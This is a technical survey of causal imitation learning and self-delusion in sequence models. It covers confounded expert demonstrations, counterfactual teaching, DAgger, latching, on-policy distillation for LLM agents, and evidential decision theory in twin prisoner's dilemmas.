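Developers also cannot use a model's accuracy at predicting a record to tell whether the record is full enough. In the slot-machine record, the expert's pulls are evidence of which arm is best. After two recorded pulls of the same arm, a reader who ignores the payouts should already be 90% sure that it is the best one. A model can therefore predict the record well by relying on evidence that is unavailable when the model chooses the arms itself.

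### What more demonstrations cannot supply

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a driving model that learns from drone footage of a highway. The human driver watches the tail light of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show that light. In the numerical version, the front car brakes half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it isn't braking and always earns the full reward. A model that copies only how often the driver accelerates will accelerate at random with probability one half, whether or not the front car is braking, and earn half the reward on average. Ten times as much footage would only give the model a more precise estimate of how often the driver accelerates.

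As with the boxes, the footage can't show what to do after the model's own mistakes. If the model accelerates while the car in front is braking, no clip shows what a good driver would do next. In every clip of a driver accelerating, the road ahead was clear, so a model that follows the pattern of those clips will keep driving as if it were clear now.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out exactly when an imitator can match an expert in a single decision. They assume that the imitator knows the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, but never sees the reward. Their first theorem supports the case for fuller records. If the imitator sees every input to the expert's decision and no hidden factor confounds the action, it can match the expert's performance by taking each action as often as the expert does given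 the same inputs.

Their second theorem covers imitators that see less than the expert. A backdoor path is a chain of influences connecting the action to the reward through the action's own causes, such as the path from acceleration back to the tail light and on to safety. The graph guarantees successful imitation if and only if some set of variables the imitator can see blocks every such path. The argument relies on pairs of worlds that fit the same graph and generate identical records, so an imitator cannot tell which world it is in, even with unlimited data. If no single policy matches the expert in both worlds, the imitator cannot be sure of success.

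The loss in this theorem comes from missing information, not self-delusion. In the driving example, a model that treated its acceleration as an intervention would correctly predict that it would earn half the reward. It would still earn only half, as would any other policy that cannot see the light, so it would need that information to match the driver.

Zhang and colleagues also show that adding variables to the record can make imitation worse. In a second highway simulation, the imitator can see the front car's speed and whether a car on the left is braking. The car on the left brakes partly because of the front car's tail light and partly because of the weather, which also affects the reward. Among clips in which that car brakes, the human driver's response to the tail light is therefore correlated with the weather. A model that used only the front car's speed reproduced the distribution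 of the expert's rewards almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.002. When the model also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.29. A full enough record therefore has to contain the right variables.

One limit of the impossibility result is that it uses only the graph, and the frequencies in a record sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone does not. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a hidden confounder in which the expert succeeds 82% of the time. From the graph and the recorded frequencies, the imitator can work out that always taking one particular action also succeeds 82% of the time, so it can match the expert's success rate without knowing what the expert knew.

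The other is that the theorem concerns the worst case. Bareinboim and colleagues drew 10,000 random causal models for each of four graphs with two decisions and compared the expert with clones. Even clones that used the wrong inputs had an average performance gap of at most 0.27%, compared with about 0.05% from sampling noise. The gap in the tail-light example is much larger because its numbers make the hidden variable decisive.

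*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) provides a criterion for longer sequences that is also both necessary and sufficient. Later decisions can help the imitator. In one of the paper's four test graphs, the imitator cannot copy the first action correctly, but a well-chosen second action removes the first action's effect on the reward.

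### Corrections from fixed data

If developers cannot add the missing variable to the record, they can sometimes correct for it by making assumptions about it. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, assume that the record contains two noisy signs, or proxies, of the hidden context. In their medical example, a clinician acts on how ill a patient really is, while the learner has only the patient's previous state Z and an imperfect measurement W. If all the variables take a limited number of values, their method computes the probability of each expert action in state s as a product of matrices:

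P(action if the state were set to s) = P(action | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

The inverse in the middle removes the distortion due to the noise. It exists only if both proxies are informative enough to distinguish the possible values of the hidden context. The method also assumes that no other hidden factor links the patient's state to the clinician's action, which the data alone cannot confirm.

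Bo and Ghassami tested this on vital signs from real intensive-care patients. They hid lactate levels from the learner and simulated a clinician who chose among three levels of support. When the mix of patients or the measurement noise changed between training and testing, their method made fewer errors than ordinary cloning. They accept that cloning from the available measurements is often sensible when nothing changes. Their method is designed to find only the action the expert would most often take in a given state, so it does not recover the expert's judgment about a particular patient.

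A second correction uses an instrumental variable, which influences the model's input but is independent of the hidden disturbance. In Shao (2025), *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, the instrument is the older part of the history. One of the test cases is airline pricing, where operating costs disturb the expert's recorded prices and also affect what the learner sees later. If each disturbance lasts at most k steps, the history up to k steps ago is independent of today's disturbance. With h(t) for the history at step t, the right policy π then satisfies:

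E[a(t) − π(h(t)) | h(t−k)] = 0

The policy's errors should average to zero given the older history. The algorithm learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones, then fits the policy to the generated histories. In the pricing simulation, it came closer to the expert than any other method Shao tested. The value of k is an assumption that generally cannot be verified from a fixed dataset. If the guess is too high, the instrument is still valid but weaker.

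Shao also bounds how far the policy can fall short of the expert. The bound grows with the square of the episode length, and one of its terms measures how much of the information only the expert could see cannot be inferred from the history. The method does not reduce that term, and its policy still conditions on past actions in the ordinary way. The method therefore offers little protection against a context that stays fixed for the whole episode, such as the arrangement of the boxes, because no part of the history is old enough to be independent of that context.

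If the causal graph is known, a third correction is to leave out misleading inputs. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested this on simulated robots in mazes. In the ant mazes, the expert sees which way a four-legged robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The graph shows that the compass influences nothing else, so the causal methods ignore it. In the humanoid mazes, ground tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass. The methods assume that the graph is correct, that hidden influences last only a few steps, and that the causal structure is the same at every step. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal after the distribution of the wind or tremors changed.

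| Maze | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Causal cloning | Best causal method that also practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Tagor and colleagues also compared the causal and ordinary versions of three of the algorithms during training, when the wind or tremors still followed the same distribution as in the expert's demonstrations. Both versions did about equally well, and the misleading sensor sometimes helped. Testing under the original conditions would therefore not have revealed the problem.

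Both cloning methods learned only from fixed demonstrations. The methods in the last column also collected their own experience in the mazes, which helped most where small errors had time to accumulate. But the same algorithms never reached the goal in either ant maze when they used the compass, so practice did not make up for the wrong inputs.

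## The view that a model should be trained on its own actions

Adding the expert's knowledge to the record works only if someone can find out what the expert knew. Other researchers would instead train the model on its own actions as well. In their view, a model misreads its own actions because every action in its training data came from someone who knew more than the history showed. Training on histories in which the model itself had acted would teach it how little its actions reveal about what the history leaves out.

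### Why the action's likelihood cancels

As explained earlier, an action's likelihood cancels from Bayes' rule when whoever chose the action used only the visible history, because it is then the same for every hidden context. If every action in the training data meets this condition, conditioning on the history h(t) after t rounds leaves only the prior and the observations, with the product running over the rounds s from 1 to t:

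P(θ | h(t)) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(o(s) | θ, h(s−1), a(s))

This posterior treats every action as an intervention, although the model reaches it by ordinary conditioning. A network that predicts such histories as well as possible therefore gives the interventional answer without a special rule for actions.

An expert's actions meet the condition only if the expert used no relevant information beyond the history, which designers can rarely check, while a model's own actions always meet it because the model sees only the history. This holds whether the model acts well or badly. Earlier versions of the model can also supply some of the data, since they could not see the hidden context either.

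In the box game, if the model opens boxes itself and is then retrained on the results, half of the new runs end with a frog, and the probability it assigns to a prize falls from 1 to the correct 1/2. Douglas and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The trainer does not need to observe the hidden context, as long as each run draws it independently of the model's action and the record includes the outcome.

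Two common shortcuts undo the cancellation. One is to mix the expert's runs with the model's without labeling them. If half come from each, the forecast settles at 3/4, which is wrong for both the expert and the model. The other is to keep only the model's successful runs. The failures have to stay in the data, because without them the opened box always contains the prize and the record looks exactly like the expert's again.

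Cancellation corrects what the model infers from its actions but doesn't improve the actions, because a model that learns to predict its own choices just learns the policy it already has. To improve, it needs another signal about what to do, such as an expert's advice or a reward.

### Counterfactual teaching, step by step

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that uses an expert's advice without letting the expert's actions into the history. Each episode goes as follows:

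1. The trainer draws a hidden context, such as which arm of a slot machine is best, and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action that the expert might take next, then samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert, who knows the context and the history so far, states what it would have done.
4. The model pays a log-loss on the probability it gave to the expert's answer. The trainer then discards that answer.
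5. The model's own action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it. The model pays an ordinary log-loss on its forecast of the response, and the next round begins.

The teaching is counterfactual because the loss depends on what the expert would have done, while the episode continues from what the model did. Backpropagation treats the sampled action as a fixed input, so no gradient flows through it.

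To see why this works, consider all the training episodes that pass through the same history. The model chose the actions in them, so by the cancellation argument, the share of episodes with each context equals the interventional posterior. The expert answers according to the context in each episode. Log-loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the overall frequency of the expert's answers, which is:

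P(a | h) = Σ P(expert chooses a | θ, h) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations)

This is the policy of the Bayesian control rule. A network trained to the optimum would therefore behave like Thompson sampling, even though no one programmed it to compute a posterior.

The table shows the difference in the data for 1,000 episodes on the five-armed slot machine, each beginning with a pull of arm 3. The payout rates and expert are the same as in the earlier example.

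| | Recorded expert pulls | Counterfactual teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Who pulled arm 3 | Expert | Model |
| Episodes in which arm 3 is best | 600 | 200 |
| Failed pulls when arm 3 is best | 150 | 50 |
| Failed pulls when another arm is best | 300 | 600 |
| Expert's next choice is arm 3 after a failure | 120 of 450 (27%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |

Both columns use the same expert and the same log-loss. The trained model's chance of repeating a failed pull differs between them only because a different party made the first pull.

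A major drawback of the method is that it needs an expert who knows the hidden context and can say what to do in situations the model's actions create, including ones the expert would never have got into. A fixed archive of demonstrations cannot provide this guidance.

### How DAgger differs

The procedure resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an older algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. Then, for several rounds, it runs the latest policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains on the full dataset.

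Training a model on its own actions was originally meant to deal with the unfamiliar states that the model reaches through its own mistakes. If the model errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, its extra loss over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, because one error can lead to errors at every remaining step. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, that bound is 10.

DAgger replaces it with a bound of about uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in states that the policy itself visits and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the same error rate holds in those states and u is 2, the main term is 0.2. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

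This argument does not involve hidden information. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks if the student can predict the expert's action probabilities exactly, because the student then makes few mistakes to recover from. But when some context is hidden from the student, even such a student needs the expert's answers on histories the student itself produced.

The two purposes also conflict over DAgger's option to let the expert take some of the actions during data collection. This keeps early episodes from going badly wrong, but if the expert knows the hidden context, its actions carry information about that context. Suppose the expert makes half of the pulls in the slot machine. After a failed pull of arm 3, a learner that cannot tell who made the pull should put the probability that arm 3 is best at 2/11, but the correct probability after the model's own pull is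 1/13. Ross and colleagues require the expert's average share of the actions to fall toward zero over the rounds, which also removes this bias in the long run.

### Latching and its sharp boundary

Engineers who build driving policies have repeatedly found that giving a policy access to its past actions makes it repeat them. For example, it keeps braking because it was braking. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this latching and attribute it to off-policy training, which leads to the posterior that conditions on past actions, whereas on-policy training leads to the interventional posterior.

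Swamy and colleagues compared the two in a slot machine with five arms, one of them correct. Each pull returns positive or negative feedback, some fraction of which is flipped at random. The expert usually pulls the correct arm. For many combinations of expert error and feedback noise, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and checked whether the learner ended up matching the expert.

The on-policy learner succeeded wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner succeeded in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept repeating the first arm it tried, so it was right in only one episode out of five, even after 2,000 steps of evidence. Both learners were exact Bayesian calculations, so the test shows how an agent using each posterior would behave, but not whether a trained network would behave the same way.

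A short derivation explains the boundary. Let e be the expert's error rate and n the fraction of flipped feedback. Suppose the off-policy learner keeps pulling a wrong arm, and follow the odds of that arm against the correct one. The expert would pull the arm with probability 1 − e if it were correct and e/(K − 1) if it were not. Each pull therefore raises the log odds of the wrong arm by:

log[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e]

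The feedback is negative with probability 1 − n, which lowers the log odds by log[(1 − n)/n], and positive with probability n, which raises them by the same amount. On average, the feedback lowers them by:

(1 − 2n) log[(1 − n)/n]

The false belief grows on average when each pull raises it more than the feedback lowers it. With e = 0.4, each pull adds log 6, or about 1.79 in natural logarithms. If n = 0.25, as in Ortega and colleagues' slot machine, the feedback removes 0.55 per pull, so the belief grows. If n = 0.05, the feedback removes 2.65, so the belief shrinks. The two effects are equal at a noise level between 9% and 10%, and near that level a small change in the feedback can decide whether the learner recovers.

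| Expert's error rate | Added to the log odds by each pull | Noise above which the false belief grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.58 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.79 | 9.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0 | None |

An expert with an error rate of 0.8 pulls all five arms equally often, so its actions give no information about which one is correct. A better expert requires cleaner feedback, which fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that the off-policy learner tolerated more noise when the expert made more mistakes. The calculation assumes that the learner pulls only the wrong arm. If it also copies the expert's mistakes, it sometimes tries the correct arm, and for e = 0.4 the boundary moves to about 14%.

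Swamy and colleagues also prove results that do not assume a Bayesian learner, measuring the average shortfall from the expert's reward as episodes get longer. For on-policy methods, only the error that remains in the long run matters, while the bound for off-policy methods adds up all the errors, including those made before the learner had enough information to avoid them. In one example, a learner walks off a cliff at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and earns nothing afterwards. It is almost certain to walk off eventually, even though its error rate approaches zero.

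The on-policy guarantee requires that the history eventually reveal enough about the context and that early mistakes be recoverable. On-policy training does not help if the feedback is pure noise or the first wrong move ends the episode.

In their remaining experiments, they trained networks to control two simulated robots, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The expert knew the target speed, which was chosen at random. The cheetah learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and the ant learner did not see the target until step 200. Plain imitation did worse when the network saw the last five time steps than when it saw only the current one. DAgger did not decline sharply when given this history, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

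These results fit the latching explanation, since the extra input that hurt imitation included the robot's own past actions. But they don't isolate latching as the cause, because DAgger also gave the learner expert advice in unfamiliar states. The two methods had equal computing budgets, but DAgger had more varied data. The averages come from four runs.

### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested a version of the idea that needs no expert during retraining. They used a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when every switch matches a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. An expert who knows the whole code flips only the wrong switches and so needs at most 15 moves.

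They trained a small transformer on the experts' games, all of which ended in success. The model could learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It also learned that the padlock opens whenever an expert finishes flipping switches. They then let the model play, relabelled the games where it had not found the code as failures, and trained it further on its own games.

They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the padlock would open next and the correct probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

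| Training | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then its own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | Not reported | 0.05% |

The model's forecasts became far more accurate after it practised, as expected from the cancellation argument. It also kept what it had learned from the experts about the ten fixed digits, which the model trained on random play never learned. Douglas and colleagues see this as the approach's practical appeal, since a model can learn most of a task efficiently from records and then remove the delusion with a modest amount of practice.

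The model's play barely changed, however. Trying five or six of the 32 possible endings would open the padlock 16% to 19% of the time, and both versions performed at about that level. A model that accounts for possible failure could keep trying other combinations, but the small rise in accuracy is little evidence that this one learned to do so.

The experiment leaves another explanation open. The model had never seen a failure before it practised, so any data containing failures might have made it less certain. A comparison with failures by somebody who knew part of the code would have tested more directly whether authorship mattered. Douglas and colleagues present the result as a demonstration on a synthetic game and leave full-scale language models to future work.

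### Who acts and who advises in current agent training

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training language-model agents on software repair, some of which use the agent's own attempts. The students were models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The last two columns give the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

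| Method | Who acts during training | What the training favours | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Student | Its own actions in attempts that pass the tests | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | The teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student actions that the teacher finds likelier than the student did | 23.4% | 26.2% |
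| DAgger-style | Both, in separate turns | The teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement learning runs used fewer training tasks, so their low scores can't be fairly compared with those of the other methods. Among the other methods, switching from the teacher's histories to the student's made little difference for the smaller model. Mixing the two worked best. Weak students often got stuck early when they acted alone, and the teacher's turns led to more useful situations.

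These gains are mainly evidence that DAgger serves its original purpose. The teacher read the same history as the student, so its actions could not reveal observations hidden from the student. The teacher may have known facts that the student didn't, such as which library functions exist, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the student mistook its own guesses for such knowledge. They did measure how far each student diverged from the teacher on histories that the student had produced. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10, then widened to 0.126 with further training. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10.

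They also counted repetitive loops, which look like latching. Loops accounted for 44% of the distilled 4B student's failures to submit a solution and 23% of the DAgger-style student's. But both students submitted something in about 98% of tasks, so loops stopped fewer than 1% of each student's attempts. Loops stopped nearly 8% of the untrained model's attempts, and supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's histories also brought this below 1%. Loops can therefore become rare without any training on the student's own actions.

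DAgger requires constant advice from a teacher, which suits tasks that use tools less well than it suits steering a car. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that many actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its result, and that the teacher also makes mistakes. In its method, the teacher corrects the student's first error and the student then continues. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses partly on-policy attempts for the same reason as DAgger, to cover the situations the student will meet.

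### Teachers who can see the answer

On-policy self-distillation comes closer to counterfactual teaching. It uses one model as both student and teacher. The student receives a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher receives the same problem with a reference solution, and gives probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's attempt. The loss pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, but the attempt continues with the student's own tokens.

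Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the student that minimizes the ideal loss gives each token the teacher's probability averaged over the solutions the teacher might be looking at, given what the student can see. Counterfactual teaching works because of this same averaging. The remaining loss equals the information that the teacher's choice of token carries about the solution beyond the visible history, and training cannot remove it. The averaged student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average.

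That result depends on the direction in which the loss compares the two distributions. Suppose that an informed teacher picks action A with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another, and that the history makes the first context 70% likely. Averaging over the contexts gives A a probability of 0.66. The reverse divergence, which Li and colleagues used in their distillation runs, would instead favour a student that gives A about 0.71, which is more decisive than its evidence warrants. Their teacher had no hidden information, so their runs did not have this problem.

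In practice, students of informed teachers often become too certain. *DAPD* (2026) attributes this to training that encourages students to predict confidently without the information behind those predictions. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving extra information to only the teacher or only the student helped slightly at first, but later reduced performance and made the student's choices much less varied. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, suggests that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, since a student may memorise it instead of learning from it. A student that practises on its own histories is therefore not guaranteed to learn the averaged policy in the proof.

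Hossain and colleagues found that the teacher outperformed the student mostly on attempts that were going wrong. They cut off failed attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model and let the student and the teacher continue from the same point. The teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. When they continued from successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. The benefit of standard self-distillation over no training fell from 3.05 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 at 8 billion.

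Hossain and colleagues then applied the loss only to attempts with a correct final answer, which raised the average gain to between 3.2 and 3.8 points at all three sizes they tested. Keeping only successes would restore the delusion in the box game, where success is a matter of luck. In maths, the answer follows from the problem, so selecting correct attempts mostly selects better reasoning. The same filter would be more dangerous for an agent whose tasks depend on facts it cannot see.

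### Which tokens carry the loss

Trainers must also decide which parts of an agent's history count toward the training loss. Standard fine-tuning for agents counts only the action tokens, so the model reads the environment's responses but isn't trained to predict them.

This choice matters for the cancellation argument because retraining corrects a model's forecast of what follows its actions only if part of the loss depends on that forecast. Action-only training on the model's own attempts can still improve how it acts, because reinforcement learning rewards action sequences that work, including those that change course after a failure. But it may leave the model's predictions about the results as deluded as before.

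In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the convention on agents that work in a computer terminal. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, computing the loss either on the actions alone or on the terminal's output as well. Action-only training left the models worse at predicting the output than they had been before fine-tuning. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning.

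Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 terminal tasks. At 4 billion parameters, the model that had also learned to predict output solved 7.2% of them on a single try, compared with 5.6% for the action-only model. At 8 billion parameters, the model that had also learned to predict output did slightly worse on single tries (11.0% compared with 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 tries (27.0% compared with 23.6%).

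These recordings were still off-policy. The study also tried a method called ECHO, which adds a small loss during reinforcement learning on the output that follows the model's own actions. This is the kind of training the cancellation argument supports. When training started from the action-only model, single-try success rose from 5.6% to 5.9% at the smaller size and fell from 12.3% to 9.6% at the larger one. Neither comparison measured whether the models treated their own commands as evidence of hidden facts, so the models may have learned to make the correct forecasts without improving at the tasks, or may not have learned to make them.

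*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to infer better beliefs from better performance. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In some runs, they rewarded predictions that resembled the true observation. In others, they rewarded resemblance to an observation from a different moment, or assigned rewards by coin flip.

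| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved on one try | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 24.7% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 2.1% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 1.9% |

The model trained on mismatched observations predicted the world much less accurately than the untrained one, yet it solved three times as many tasks and rarely got stuck in loops. The trained models more often considered several actions and revised their choices, which can break a loop regardless of what the model infers about its past actions. Fewer loops after training are therefore weak evidence that the training eliminated self-delusion.

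### Poor rewards and unfamiliar deployments

Reinforcement learning removes a harmful inference only if the reward penalises its consequences. Suppose a grader rewards the model in the bridge example only for internal consistency. Keeping the guessed date then scores as well as correcting it, and better if the correction leaves a visible contradiction.

Wu and colleagues show that training on rewards for intermediate steps is guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome if and only if, at every history, every action that maximises the total step reward also maximises the chance of final success. A score based only on the latest result can violate this condition, because earlier evidence may change which action is best. In the slot machine example, a score based only on the last payout would give the model no reason to add up the evidence from earlier pulls.

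Even with good rewards, what a model learns depends on the situations in which it practised. The cancellation argument yields correct posteriors for the mix of hidden contexts in training. If a company trains an agent in software projects where nearly every function name it guesses exists, the agent will learn to trust its guesses, and it will still trust them in projects where they are unreliable. Similarly, the simulated ants that practised with a misleading compass never reached the goal once the wind changed.

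A history can also contain actions that the model did not choose. Suppose that an expert pulls arm 3 of the slot machine and hands over to the model before the payout appears. The model should raise its probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to 60%. If it was trained only on its own pulls and cannot tell who made this one, its estimate will stay at 20%. Coding agents often continue work that a programmer or a stronger model began. Marking who chose each action, as Ortega and colleagues recommend, would let one network learn to treat an expert's choices, but not its own, as evidence, provided that its training includes enough histories of both kinds.

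## The view that an agent's own actions are evidence

The approaches so far all aim for an agent that learns nothing about hidden facts from its own choices. But in at least one situation, an agent plausibly can learn something from them. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice. Whatever leads one copy to choose an option will tend to lead the other to choose it too, so each copy can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, build a general theory of agents on this idea.

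### Agents that predict themselves

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, an agent has beliefs about an environment and acts on it from outside. Meulemans and colleagues replace the environment with a universe, a probability distribution over the whole stream of actions and percepts (observations together with any rewards). Each universe λ therefore specifies how the agent itself behaves and how its surroundings, including any other agents, respond. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it gives each one a weight w(λ).

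With h for the history, a for the next action and o for the percept that follows, the weights yield two forecasts:

P(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)

P(o | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(o | h, a)

The first is the self-model, which predicts the agent's own next action, and the second is the environment model. Between the two, the agent updates its weights on the action:

w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)

The Bayesian control rule omits this factor, λ(a | h). When it is included, an action can change beliefs about the agent's surroundings if the agent's behavior and surroundings vary together across universes.

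For example, suppose an agent knows that another player runs the same weights but doesn't know how likely those weights are to cooperate. In one universe, the weights make each player cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. The two universes are equally likely, and within each the players draw their actions independently. Before acting, the agent gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. If it conditions on its own cooperation, the probability of the first universe rises to 90%, and the chance that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it conditions on its own defection, the chance falls to 18%. Neither player influences the other, but their actions are correlated in the agent's beliefs because it doesn't know which universe it is in.

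The ideal agent plans ahead with the environment model and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that needs less computation because it compares only its next actions and relies on the self-model to predict its later ones. As the self-model learns that the agent keeps picking improved actions, its predictions come to include those improvements, so the agent in effect plans more than one step ahead. But they also construct a case in which an agent with any fixed planning depth never reaches the best policy, even though its hypotheses include the truth.

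### Where the similarity comes from

Meulemans and colleagues name two sources of similarity between agents. One is shared creation, as with AI systems built on the same base model or organisms that share genes. The other is convergence, where separate agents arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks. In both cases, the agents' behavior has a common cause, and an agent uncertain about that cause can learn about it from its own behavior.

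They measure the link by comparing the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent's policy π and its environment ν were independent:

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))]

In the example, each kind of weights has probability 1/2 for either player. If the players' weights were independent, the probability that both are cooperative would be 1/4, but it is 1/2, so S is log 2, or one bit. If S is zero for every universe, the agent's beliefs about itself and about its surroundings are independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent then behaves exactly like a standard agent that never treats its actions as evidence.

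They also argue that such links are normal under a sensible prior. If simpler universes get more weight, a universe with two identical agents has an advantage over one with two different agents, because a program can describe the shared agent once and reuse it. They prove that a standard simplicity prior, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, always links policies to environments to some degree. But the proof constructs artificial families of programs, so it doesn't show how strong the link should be for any real pair of agents. They also note that a prior with strong links can make the same predictions as one without them.

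### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Similarity matters most for choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays one round against a copy of itself. With one common set of payoffs, the agent receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, ranks an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. Causal decision theory, associated with Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, ranks an action by what it would bring about. In the notation for seeing and setting an action, with U for the payoff:

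Evidential value of a = Σ P(o | a) U(a, o)

Causal value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) U(a, o)

Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's, cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, that is, when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. For an exact copy that gets the same input and makes no random choices, q = 1, so the agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. For the player in the earlier example, q = 0.82, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72.

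The causal calculation uses the same probability, p, that the other player cooperates for both options. Cooperating is worth 3p, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is worth 1 + p more whatever p is. With p at 50%, as in the example, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule does not, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The second reason is about convenience. In the puzzle with the prize and the frog, the model also has conditional probabilities available, and they give the wrong forecast.

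They also argue, more fundamentally, that treating an action as an intervention makes sense if the agent stands outside the system it models and disturbs what would otherwise have happened. An agent that is part of the universe disturbs nothing, because its deliberation is one of the universe's own processes. If it reasoned as though it stood outside, they argue, it would ignore real evidence and predict other agents less accurately.

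### Learning that the other player is a copy

An agent may not know whether it faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated game between two identical agents. Each starts with probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. The agents care only about the current round, so future rewards give them no reason to cooperate. The payoffs differ slightly from those above. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperation is then the better choice when the probability of facing a copy exceeds 1/2.

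At first both defect, but every matching round is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. A copy of a defector is certain to have defected too, whereas an independent player would have done so with probability m. The probability of a copy is therefore:

α / (α + (1 − α) m)

Suppose that 10% of the prior is on policies that always defect, and that each round of mutual defection rules out half of the remaining alternatives.

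| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a copy, α = 0.20 | Probability of a copy, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.10 | Not reached | 0.34 |

The agents that start at 0.20 switch to cooperation in the fourth round and cooperate from then on. Those that start at 0.05 always defect, even though they are also copies of each other. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues rely on the simplicity argument to justify a large α.

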